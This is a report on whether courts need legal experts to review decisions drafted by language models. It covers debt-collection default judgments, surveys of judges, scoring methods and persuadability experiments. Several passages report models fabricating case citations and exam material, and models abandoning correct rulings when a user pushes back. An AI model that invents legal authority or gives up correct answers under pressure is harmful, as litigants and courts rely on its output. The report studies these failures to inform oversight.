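# Do legal decisions made by language models need expert review?

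## What is being decided, and what expert review means

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, can read a court file and answer legal questions about it. Courts, tribunals and government agencies now use them to sort cases, check filings, draft rulings and suggest outcomes. All of these outputs count here as legal decisions because each applies law to the facts of a case. Models get some of these decisions wrong, and the usual safeguard is to have a lawyer or judge check them. Many courts lack the time to do this, and it is still unclear how often the check is necessary and how well it works.

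### One debt file

In a Los Angeles debt-collection case, for example, a company that buys unpaid credit card debts sues someone over an old balance. The person never answers, which is normal, as only 6% of defendants in these cases do. The company then asks for a default judgment, a ruling in its favor that the court can make because the other side did not respond.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. Court staff receive as many as 30,000 such requests a year. The average file is about 55 pages long, some of them scanned images, and contains the complaint, the request and usually a sworn declaration with business records attached. A research attorney (a lawyer who works for the court) has about four minutes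 per file to verify more than a dozen statutory requirements. These include whether the evidence supports the date of the last payment, whether the company sued within four years of that date, whether the papers show every company that has owned the debt since the original lender wrote it off, and whether the company is now asking for more than it did in its complaint.

A model could act on this file at several points, the earliest of which is sorting. California has special requirements for debt buyers, so someone has to separate their cases from those of original lenders. In a sample of 200 cases, the researchers found two that the court's filing system had mislabeled. A sorting mistake is easy to miss later, because every following step can be done correctly using the wrong checklist.

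The team's own tool, the Default Assistant, then checks each requirement, marks it as satisfied or not satisfied, and quotes the passages that support its answer. A model could go on to propose an outcome, but that also requires knowing the legal effect of each defect. A lawsuit filed too late should fail altogether, an inflated request should lead to a smaller judgment, and a missing address may only mean that the company has to amend its complaint.

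After that, somebody has to write the order. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles court began piloting a different tool in February 2026. The tool, from the company Learned Hand, can draft orders and research memos. How much work such a draft saves depends on the case and the model. In *Judging AI* (2025), a federal judge describes asking a tool built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date, to draft findings in a voting-rights case after the real ruling was out. Two or three of the draft's twelve pages were relevant. It applied the same legal test as the judge had, so a reader who checked only whether the test was right would have noticed no problem. But the judge suspected that the tool had picked that test only because the side proposing it had filed more briefs.

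The last step is the decision itself. A court could in principle let a model enter the judgment without human review, but the Default Assistant leaves the final decision to staff attorneys and judges. In an experiment with law students, the tool made reviewers faster and more accurate.

*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, treats some early steps in a case as judicial rather than clerical work. It lists triage and document classification, along with drafting, among the core functions of a judge, but places case routing under court management.

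### What judges use the tools for

American federal judges report using AI mostly for research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) sent a survey to 502 randomly selected judges in December 2025 and got 112 replies (22.3%). According to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), the team knows of no earlier random-sample survey of federal judges' AI use. Of those who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, though only 22.4% did so weekly or daily.

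Of the 110 judges who answered a question about what they used AI for, 30.0% said legal research and 15.5% said reviewing documents. Far fewer used it for tasks closer to the ruling. 4.5% used it to "inform decisions," 1.8% (two judges) to draft documents that they file in cases, such as orders and opinions, and 1.8% (also two judges) to "make decisions."

The headline figure is less certain than it looks. On the question about uses, 51% of judges said they do not use AI in their work at all, though fifteen of them had just reported using one of the tools. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, which does not account for the possibility that judges with strong views on AI were more likely to reply. The small numbers who reported using AI for deciding and drafting also depend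 on what judges were willing to say about a sensitive subject.

Rulings rely on legal research, so errors in the research can carry into the ruling. One judge told the researchers about a law clerk who had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases the tool cited were fake. The clerk was in a good position to notice because they had just done the research by hand.

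### Experts, non-experts and review

In this report, an expert is a person with legal training and experience in the kind of case at hand. The experience matters as much as the training, because a good tax lawyer may never have seen a debt buyer's chain of title. A non-expert is someone without legal training, such as a layperson, a crowd worker (someone who does small paid tasks online) or an untrained clerk.

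Researchers draw the line between experts and non-experts in different places, so each study's definition matters. *JudgmentLens* (2026), a project on helping ordinary people read court judgments, surveyed 34 people with no legal education, training or job. Participants also had to have been through a lawsuit or something similar, so they were much more familiar with courts than the average person. Law students fall between experts and non-experts, so they have their own label in this report. The 66 students in the experiment by Worledge and colleagues knew legal vocabulary and got 80 minutes of training, but they were new to collections cases, whereas court staff have often had months of practice, handled hundreds of files and received feedback from judges.

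Expert review means a check by a legal expert who has the power to change the model's output before it takes effect. Sampling last month's judgments for errors may be useful, but it isn't expert review in this sense, because those judgments have already affected the people in those cases. A lawyer who has to sign whatever the model produces isn't reviewing it either, because they can't change it. An override occurs when a reviewer replaces the model's answer.

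Even with this definition, "review" can mean two different jobs. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, separates errors that are present in a draft, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the model missed. A reviewer can catch an invented citation by looking it up, but nothing in the draft points to a missing precedent, so finding one requires redoing the research. A court that asks for "careful review" may therefore be asking for an hour's work or a day's. Williams adds that nobody can say how much care is enough without knowing how often a tool fails, how badly, and how often reviewers notice.

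Arguments about keeping "a human in the loop" tend to merge three questions:

- Must a human look at the output at all?
- Must that human be a legal expert?
- Must the human make the decision, as opposed to checking one that the model has made?

California's courts distinguished human review from expert review long before language models. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Default Prove-Up Process* (2014) explains that a court clerk could grant a default judgment in a collection case when the request required no interpretation of law, for instance when a contract fixed the amount. The clerk confirmed the calculations and the case was over. When the amount required legal interpretation or was unusual, for example because it exceeded what the documents showed, a judge had to decide the request. Some courts sent every request to a judge, but in the others a legal expert saw only some requests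 and a clerk decided the rest. In Orange County, requests took 5 days on average with a clerk and 33 with a judge, though part of that gap must come from judges getting the more complicated requests.

The expert who checks may also be someone other than the person who rules. In Los Angeles, a research attorney reviews the file and a judge decides. Williams notes that New York's court advisers take a position on who decides, since they let judges delegate drafting to AI but not judgment.

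Whether anyone needs to review a model's legal decisions depends partly on how often the model makes errors and how much harm they do. Whether the reviewer needs legal training depends on whether people without it catch the same mistakes as people with it. Error rates can't settle whether a defendant is owed a decision by a human judge, because someone could hold that view even if the model is more accurate.

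### Easy cases and hard cases

California's division of labor works only if someone can tell which requests need legal interpretation. The standard account of why some do comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car, or an airplane. Hart argued that a general word like "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by "a penumbra of debatable cases." In those cases, logic can show what follows if a toy car is a vehicle, but not whether it is one, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding."

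A hard case here is one in which the law allows more than one defensible answer or is difficult to apply to the facts. Hart's penumbra covers the first kind, such as whether roller skates count as a vehicle under a rule banning vehicles from a park. In the second kind, the four-year limit on debt claims may be clear, but the date of the last payment is in a bad scan that contradicts another page. Legal training helps a lot with the first kind, while time and a good search tool may help more with the second.

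Hart also described how a judge can fail to notice that a case is in the penumbra. The judge thinks of an ordinary car, picks out some of its features (it runs on land, can carry a person and propels itself) and treats these as the test for every case. The judge then bans an electric toy car big enough to sit in and allows a bicycle, whatever the ban was for. This is one form of formalism, which means deciding by the letter of the rule and giving little weight to fairness or sympathy. A model can make the same mistake, as can anyone who works from a checklist.

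The American legal scholar Lon Fuller thought that Hart had conceded too little. In a reply the same year, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller asked about patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that this is an attack on the core. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles in the park should keep the memorial out. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose. If Fuller is right, a screening method that relies on wording alone will classify some hard cases as easy. That seems correct, but such cases are presumably rare, so the problem is less damaging to screening than it sounds.

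How rare difficult cases are depends on where the files come from. Hart complained that the legal realists, a group of American scholars who stressed how uncertain law is, concentrated on difficult appeals and took these for the whole of law. Schauer notes that Karl Llewellyn, a leading realist, admitted the sample was skewed and likened litigated cases to rare diseases. Similarly, how often a model needs correcting on appeals tells us little about how often it needs correcting on unanswered debt claims. But uncontested cases are not always easy. When Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments that the Los Angeles court had granted, they found that 4% had defects that should have blocked the judgment entirely.

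Lawyers also distinguish between rules and standards. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) defines a rule as attaching a determinate result to one or more triggering facts. A 65 mph speed limit is a rule. The duty to take reasonable care is a standard, and a judge or jury decides afterwards whether the driver met it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards. Kaplow argues that rules usually cost more to write and standards tend to cost more to apply.

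Some rules are hard to apply, and some standards are easy. "No vehicles in the park" is a rule with many borderline cases. Reasonable care is a standard, but even a non-lawyer can see that a driver who texts while running a red light has not met it. The debt file involves both. The four-year limit is a rule, while deciding whether a declaration is good enough evidence of the debt takes more judgment. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the requirements on hearsay (statements made outside court and offered as proof). If they adopt it, a model using the old checklist will keep passing files that the court would now reject, until someone changes the instructions.

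### Measuring agreement

A court cannot tell from this which of its own files are hard. A practical test is to give the same file to several experts separately and see whether their answers agree. If they don't, the case is disputed, which is a measurable sign that it is hard. Counting how often people agree is more difficult than it sounds.

Worledge and colleagues had trained law students mark the same 188 files independently. On whether the evidence supported the charge-off balance, the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, pairs of readers agreed 92% of the time. That sounds excellent. But nearly all the files met the requirement, and two people who each ticked "satisfied" on 91% of files at random, without opening any, would agree about 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

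kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With the figures above, kappa is (0.92 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84), or 0.50. Agreement could exceed chance by at most 16 percentage points, and the students exceeded it by 8. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance can change which question shows more agreement. The students agreed less often on whether the request matched the complaint, 90% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.61, because their answers varied more, which lowered chance agreement.

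Scores for a model have the same weakness. *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in criminal courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), gives the example of a group in which fewer than 5% of people reoffend. A model that predicts that no one will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time but is useless.

Kappa is undefined when every reader gives the same answer on every file, as happened with two of the seven requirements, because chance agreement is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. When almost every file gets the same answer, a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Kappa also doesn't measure whether the readers are right, since two readers can share a mistake. Worledge and colleagues had a third student mark each file and took the majority's answer as correct.

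## Scoring the model: what counts as a correct legal decision

Researchers score a model by comparing its decisions with a reference answer, which they treat as correct. One kind of reference answer is a majority vote among three law students, which works well enough for a checklist question, such as whether a company sued in time. Researchers who test models on sentences, draft judgments and appeals have used others: the result that legal doctrine requires, the average of what real judges decided, examiners' marks, and the preferences of experts who don't know which answers came from a model. The choice matters because the same behavior can count as a success against one reference answer and a failure against another.

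### The result that doctrine requires

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, decide an appeal that federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Spamann and Kloehn (2016) ran that experiment for *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*. Their 32 judges (Posner and Saran count 31) each spent 55 minutes on the case, a slightly changed version of a real war-crimes appeal from an international tribunal.

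The researchers varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, meaning an earlier ruling on the same issue. They also varied how sympathetically the file portrayed the defendant, which had no legal bearing on the appeal. Each judge saw only one of the four versions, so differences between the groups show what influenced the judges.

Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges in the experiment, but precedent did not. Law professors who answered a survey had predicted that precedent would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. GPT-4o and a group of law students took part in the same experiment, and both followed precedent and were not influenced by sympathy. Posner and Saran then tried prompts meant to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

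GPT-4o did better than the judges when scored against doctrine, but both it and the students did badly when scored against the judges' decisions. The doctrinal score is also open to question here, since Spamann and Kloehn describe the precedent as weak, and a judge who gives little weight to a weak precedent hasn't clearly made a legal error.

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, has a firmer reference answer. It reuses a case from *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), in which 61 federal judges each had 50 minutes to reach a decision. In the case, a driver gives a friend a lift and the friend is hurt in an accident (Lawtee Blog, *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*). The judge has to choose which state's law applies.

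In Klerman and Spamann's experiment, the accident happens in Kansas or Nebraska, and both people live in the other state. The court sits in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming applies the law of the place where the accident happened, which is a rule. South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which is a standard; here, that is the state where both people live. The researchers also varied which side was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

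GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of the scenarios, and the judges did so in 52%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, but some other models did.

There are only two possible answers, so a judge who guessed would be right about half the time. A judge who always chose full compensation would also score 50%, because each state's law is the correct choice in half of the eight versions. The judges' score of 52% therefore doesn't show that they were guessing. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann report that many of them awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. The score may also understate how well courts handle such questions, because federal judges normally have law clerks to work through them first.

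Comparing a model's answer with a reference answer based on legal doctrine is a good test of whether the model applies a settled rule to known facts. The best models of late 2025 were very reliable by that measure, but the experimenters had given them the facts. A model working from a debt file must first find the facts, and a perfect score on choice of law is no evidence that it can.

### When a judge departs from the rule

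Posner and Saran follow Klerman and Spamann in counting any departure from the law as an error. They accept that this is a simplification, since a standard gives judges discretion and a judge who reaches an unexpected result may be using that discretion.

Their earlier paper has a broader version of this objection. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes its claim that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength," because judges can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad outcome. The damages cap is a plausible example. A judge may know which state's law applies and still be unwilling to apply a cap that would leave an injured passenger with part of the bill.

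Probably not all of the judges' departures were of this kind. A blog post also titled *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Lutzi, 2023) includes a summary by Klerman and Spamann, who say that judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to follow the older place-of-accident rule instead. That looks more like habit than a search for the fairest result. The judges also somewhat favored plaintiffs, but they did not favor whichever party was more sympathetic. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, mentions that some judges made plain factual or legal mistakes.

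Reading the judges' reasons would help to show whether a judge departed from a rule on purpose or by mistake. A judge who meant to depart from it can say so, and an appeal court can then decide whether the departure was justified. A score that records only the outcome treats this judge the same as one who misread the file.

In the lecture, Posner pointed out that law students are as rigid as the models and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Most people would say no, but that may be because students lack experience with witnesses, evidence and difficult parties. This inexperience doesn't make them wrong to follow a precedent, so the argument against the models is weaker than it sounds. In some legal decisions, the law calls for a student's strictness. If a debt buyer sued after the four-year limit, for example, the judge should simply apply the limit.

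The objection is stronger where the law deliberately leaves room for judgment, or where a rule produces a result that its drafters can't have wanted. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) tests how models, laypeople and legal professionals handle such cases. These cases also affect how a court should set up expert review. If human judges are valuable because they know when to depart from a rule, a reviewer who checks only whether the model followed the rule won't add that value.

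### The average of real judges

The law rarely dictates an exact prison sentence. It may set a range, and two careful judges can choose different sentences within it. Evaluators could ask many judges to choose a sentence and compare the model's sentence with their average.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon, 2026) compares sentences given by GPT, Gemini and Claude models with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The researchers used three kinds of prompt: one with just the case, one that included examples, and one that told the model to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did, and all the models deviated less from the judges' mean than the judges did. The researchers conclude that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than human judges.

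The finding on consistency is valuable in itself, since two people who did the same thing should not get very different sentences from different judges. But the claim about accuracy depends on what the benchmark counts as correct.

Suppose five judges impose 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years for the same crime. The mean is 8 years, and the judges are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 years from it, an average of 2.4. A program that always returned the mean would score a perfect zero on this test without reading the file or knowing any law. One that always answered 6 years would be 2 years from the mean, so it would also beat the average judge.

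Perry and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, but they call the mean a conservative benchmark, reasoning that a model that beats the judges on it is closer to any plausible right answer. Their argument has some merit, because averaging cancels out many individual quirks, such as one judge's unusual harshness. The mean of 123 judges is therefore probably a better guide than one judge picked at random.

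But being closer to the mean does not guarantee being closer to the right answer. If the right sentence in the example were 12 years, the five judges would be off by 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 years, an average of 4. The program that always answers 6 would be off by 6, so it would do worse than the average judge even though it is closer to the mean. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that judges share. If judges as a group are too lenient in rape cases, a model that matches their mean is too lenient in every such case.

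Two cases are also too few to show whether a model responds to what makes one crime worse than another. A better test would change a relevant fact, such as a previous conviction, and check whether the model's sentence changes about as much as the judges' mean sentence. A program that returned one fixed number for every assault would fail this check. The test would then change an irrelevant fact and check that the model's sentence stays the same.

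### Examiners' marks

A draft judgment can reach the right outcome for bad reasons, or give good reasons but leave out something the law requires. Comparing outcomes would miss both problems, but an examiner who reads the whole document can catch them.

Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, selects its members partly by examination. Candidates need a law degree, a professional legal qualification and at least five years' experience in public procurement and civil law. They answer 50 single-choice questions for up to 100 points, then have two hours to work through a case in writing for another 100. An interview is worth up to 30 more.

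In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the 2025 exam: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik-11B, a much smaller Polish model. The Chamber's support office had started the project to find out how much such tools could help the Chamber's adjudicators. The team built the models a search system covering procurement law and past rulings, and tuned it on five earlier exams.

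The models did well enough on the knowledge test, but none passed the written part. The best judgment scored 37 out of 100. The models invented material, cited the wrong provisions and argued poorly, in prose that the examiners found deceptively fluent. Karp and colleagues cite a similar gap in Brazil, where models passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam but did badly at drafting legal documents.

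So a court that relied on the knowledge test would have greatly overestimated how well these models draft. The team's trial runs on old exams were also misleading, because the results had looked fairly satisfactory before the official committee marked the real exam.

The low marks went to GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out in the spring of 2025 and have been followed by several generations of models. The closest results for newer models come from other tasks. GPT-5 got a perfect score on choice of law. Gemini 3 Pro's results were less encouraging. *Gemini-3 Benchmarkathon* tested it on law questions from the public part of a knowledge benchmark, where it scored 44, compared with 28 on the full set of law questions. When its answer was not fully correct, it was wrong 86% of the time, rather than partly right or a refusal to guess. Neither task involves writing a judgment for a committee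 of specialists, so the results don't show how close today's models would come to a pass.

Examiners' marks also have a weakness, because examiners differ. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* quotes Posner as saying, "There isn't an objective grade." Posner thinks most exams have a range of reasonable grades, and that graders' standards drift as they tire while working through a pile. A mark of 37 is low enough that these differences hardly matter, but they would matter for a model that scored close to the pass mark, particularly when the whole result rests on one case.

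A model's mark also depends on the scale used. According to early reports, GPT-4 beat the average human on the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam. Karp and colleagues recount that later researchers compared its score more conservatively with the official distribution and put it between the 40th and 60th percentile.

Since expert marking is slow and expensive, many researchers have a second model do it. Posner and four other professors had a model regrade exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations, and its grades correlated highly with the professors' grades, in some cases almost as closely as a professor's own second marking would. In Poland, however, a model's evaluations often diverged from the committee's.

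Both results can be true, because correlation mostly measures whether two graders rank papers in the same order. A grader who added 30 points to every paper would correlate perfectly with the original marks and still pass people who should fail. The Polish models were also grading text written by models, and Karp and colleagues cite research that found model graders biased toward such text. A court can reasonably use a model to rank drafts or flag a few for a second look. But deciding whether a draft is good enough to issue requires a pass mark, and at least some human experts have to set it.

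### Experts' blind preferences

Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than grading either one. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, with sixteen contract law professors at fourteen American law schools. The professors wrote questions like those students ask in office hours, and the researchers picked 40. Some asked about a case or a doctrine, some asked how the law applied to a short set of facts, and others raised a question of policy.

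Each professor answered some of the questions, as did two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. NotebookLM could consult the casebook that all sixteen professors teach from. The professors then judged 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers, each time choosing the one they would rather give to a student. They preferred the model's answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. All sixteen favored the models overall, and the professor who favored them least chose the model's answer in 56% of comparisons.

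Graders could also flag an answer as harmful, meaning likely to mislead a student or get in the way of learning. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers and 12.1% of the professors'. The rates for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

A win rate depends on the opponent. Individual professors' answers won between 3% and 51% of their contests with the models, so a court that compared a model with its best lawyer would get a very different number from one that compared it with its worst. Salinas and colleagues deal with this by fitting a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking chess players and sports teams. It gives each author *i* a strength *s*, and estimates the strengths from all the comparisons together:

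probability that *i*'s answer beats *j*'s = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

An author three times as strong as another should win 75% of the time. Gemini ranked first in strength, the best professor second and NotebookLM third.

The professors seem to have preferred the models' answers for their content as well as their style. Longer answers won more often, but when the researchers predicted the winner from length, structure, tone and other surface features, the models won more often than predicted.

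Whether the professors shared a standard for judging that content is less clear. On questions that applied law to a set of facts, which are the closest to legal decisions, pairs of professors agreed on the better answer about 65% of the time. Salinas and colleagues regard this as evidence of a shared standard because it is well above the lowest agreement possible given how often the models won. But it is only slightly above chance. If two professors chose at random, each picking Gemini's answer 74% of the time, they would agree on about 62% of pairs, which leaves a kappa below 0.1. On policy questions, they agreed 77% of the time, and the same rough calculation gives a kappa of nearly 0.4. The professors clearly preferred the models' answers, but on applied questions they may have had different reasons.

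The professors compared the models in August 2025. To cover newer models, the team used another model, Llama-4 Maverick, as the judge, after checking that it matched the professors' majority about as well as the most typical professor did. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first, and every model scored above the human average. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

All this is good evidence about short explanations of contract law but weak evidence about rulings, only partly because rulings are longer. The professors were choosing what to show a student, who can ask a follow-up question and will hear the topic discussed in class. The preferred answer can also be wrong, and one answer can win even when both are wrong. For a court, the share of answers flagged as harmful is probably more informative than the win rate.

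### Who argued the case better

These reference answers all leave out how much the result of a contested case depends on the parties' lawyers. A model could get every clear case right and still rule for whoever writes the better brief when the law leaves the answer open.

Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this with simulated appeals in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They used fifteen real cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one appeal judge had dissented in each case, so competent judges had disagreed and there was no safe reference answer. Four models of different ability acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, the same number for each side of every case. Twenty judge set-ups then decided the cases, making 24,000 decisions in total. The set-ups used various models, most of them with both more and less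 time to reason.

The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random. If a judge model cared only about the merits, each advocate would therefore win about half the time. The score measures how far the results depart from that:

persuadability = |wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| / (2 × number of contests)

The score runs from 0, when two advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. If one advocate wins 75% of contests, the score is 0.25.

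All twenty set-ups were persuadable. On average, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge model. When the strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, met the weakest, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 won 63% to just over 90% of the time. With large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges, it won about 66% to 79% of the time.

A judge can be right to favor the better advocate. If that advocate raises a legal point that the other missed, the judge should be more likely to agree, and the decision is better for it. Suttle and Lillis tested whether this explained the better advocates' advantage by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. If it did, the summaries should have helped the weak advocates catch up. They helped a little, but the gaps between advocates mostly remained.

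Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the judge models did, but neither shared the judge models' consistent ranking of GPT-4o as the worst. The judge models seem to respond partly to something that trained readers don't value. This evidence is only suggestive, because the graduates agreed with each other on just 100 of the 180 pairs (a kappa of 0.12).

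The order of the arguments has no legal significance, so its effect is easier to judge. When the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, the large commercial models changed their decisions in 11% to 18% of cases. Other models changed theirs more often, and GPT-5 nano on its minimal reasoning setting did so in 58% of cases.

That same set-up had the lowest persuadability score of the twenty. A low score is a good sign only if the model also gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed. Deciding cases by coin flip would score zero, because advocates' arguments could not affect the result.

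Suttle and Lillis also tested one-sided arguments, which are relevant to default judgments. Each model decided a case on the facts alone, then was given an argument for the opposite result. The large commercial models changed their answer 7% to 19% of the time. The larger models that anyone can download, from DeepSeek and Qwen, changed theirs 74% to 93% of the time. A court might choose one of these downloadable models to keep confidential files on its own computers. The test cases were difficult appeals, and a model should be harder to sway on whether a deadline was missed. But a court that plans to use such a model for uncontested claims should first run this test on its own files.

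Claude Sonnet 4.5 yielded to an opposing argument 11% to 18% of the time when the researchers presented the argument alone. That rose to 55% to 66% when they also showed the model its own earlier decision and argued against it as a user would. A clerk who disputes a correct answer in a chat window may well lead the model to change it to a wrong one.

Good lawyers win cases in front of human judges too, and a court would most like to know whether the models are more or less persuadable than those judges. Suttle (2026) notes in *Judge Dread?* that nobody knows, because finding out would require experiments on judges.

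### Choosing a reference answer

Scoring should start with what would make the decision wrong. If the law allows only one result on the facts, as with a filing deadline or a missing document, the reference answer should be that result. Several experts should work it out separately, without seeing the model's answer, because it may influence them. The test files should resemble the court's real ones, including bad scans. It also helps to report wrongly granted requests separately from wrongly returned ones, because wrongly granting a judgment against someone who never appeared does more harm than sending a sound request back for a second review.

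For criminal sentences, damages and other amounts, the spread of real judges' decisions is more useful than their mean alone. An answer outside that range needs an explanation, but one inside it may be acceptable even if it isn't close to the average. Legal limits still apply, so a sentence above the statutory maximum is wrong even if many judges would favor it.

Draft orders and judgments need to be marked by examiners who know the field. The examiners should see a mixture of human and model drafts without knowing which is which. They should record any error that would change the outcome separately from the overall mark, because good prose and tidy structure can otherwise make up for a wrong provision. Asking reviewers which draft they prefer, without telling them who wrote it, takes less work. This method suits research summaries or letters that explain a ruling, where several versions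 would be acceptable, but it needs a separate count of errors for the same reason.

Contested cases on open questions of law have no single reference answer to score against. A court can still check whether the model's decision stays the same after changes that should make no difference, such as reordering the briefs, polishing the weaker side's argument, or making the defendant more likeable. A model can pass this test and still decide wrongly, but one that fails is unsafe to rely on for that kind of case, however well it scores elsewhere.

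Many tools need more than one of these. The Los Angeles debt file needs a doctrinal answer on each statutory requirement and an examiner's mark on the order. It helps to compare every score with what a program would get without reading the file, because nearly every file meets some of the requirements, and a program that always answered "met" would score well on those. Where the experts disagree, a model that departs from the majority may have given an answer that a competent lawyer would defend, so those files need separate treatment.

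## Finding the cases on which legal experts disagree

A court can find its disputed cases by having two experts independently label the same sample of files. If they agree, their answer becomes the reference answer, and if they don't, a third expert decides. The court records which files the third expert decided and scores the model on those separately.

Researchers often treat disagreement between experts as noise, let a third expert's vote settle it, and report one score for all cases. That score can hide a difference between how well a model does on clear cases and how well it does on disputed ones.

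### Unnamed articles in French judgments

In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure for a form of case classification. French courts often apply a rule from the Civil Code without giving its article number, so a lawyer who searches for the number misses those decisions. For instance, one court applied Article 2274, which presumes good faith, by writing that a debtor's growing rent arrears did not prove bad faith on their own. The researchers wanted to know whether a model could recognize such passages.

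They took 1,015 short passages from first-instance civil courts, about 50 words each, and paired each one with an article that it might be applying. The experts were three of the researchers themselves, all trained in French civil law. Two of them labeled every pair, and the third acted as adjudicator for the 339 pairs on which they disagreed. One of the two was clearly stricter about what counts as applying an article:

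| | Lenient expert: yes | Lenient expert: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Stricter expert: yes** | 425 | 83 |
| **Stricter expert: no** | 256 | 251 |

The two agreed on 425 + 251 = 676 pairs, or 66.6%. The stricter expert answered yes to 508 pairs (50%) and the lenient one to 681 (67%). If they had given those answers at random, both would have said yes about 34% of the time and both would have said no about 16% of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. Cohen's kappa is then:

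kappa = (0.666 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.33

This kappa is lower than the 0.50 and 0.61 that law students reached on two of the questions about Los Angeles debt files. About half of the shortfall from perfect agreement comes from one expert being stricter than the other. If the lenient expert had accepted every passage that the stricter one accepted, they would still have disagreed on 173 pairs, and kappa would have been 0.66. The rest comes from pairs that they ranked differently.

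The adjudicator answered no to 314 of the 339 disputed pairs (92.6%) and sided with the stricter expert 73.5% of the time. This is weak evidence that the adjudicator endorsed the stricter expert's judgment, because someone who answered no to every disputed pair without reading it would have sided with that expert 76% of the time. The adjudicator also never labeled the 676 pairs on which the experts agreed, so we don't know how many of the 425 pairs that both experts labeled yes would have received a yes from the adjudicator.

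The choice of expert even changes which model scores higher. Google's Gemma 2 27B answered yes to 94% of the pairs, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 22%. Gemma matched the lenient expert's labels 69% of the time, compared with 47% for Llama. But Llama matched the final reference answers 65% of the time, compared with 49% for Gemma.

### What the experts disagreed about

The adjudicator answered no for 147 of the disputed pairs (43%) because the passage only reported facts or what a party had claimed, and for 61 (18%) because a more specialized body of law applied in place of the Civil Code article. For the remaining pairs, the adjudicator answered no to 106 and yes to 25.

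Three of the disputes show how much they can differ. Article 2251 defines when someone has given up the right to argue that a claim came too late. In one passage, a party denies having given up that right and recites the legal test. One expert thought the passage applied the article, but the other two pointed out that the party was speaking, not the court, which largely settles the question.

Another passage said that a copy of a credit agreement was only "a beginning of proof in writing," a phrase that comes from Article 1361. The lenient expert recognized the phrase and answered yes. The stricter expert answered no because the agreement was for consumer credit, which has its own code and rules of proof. The adjudicator agreed with the stricter expert. Seeing the problem takes legal knowledge that is in neither the passage nor the article.

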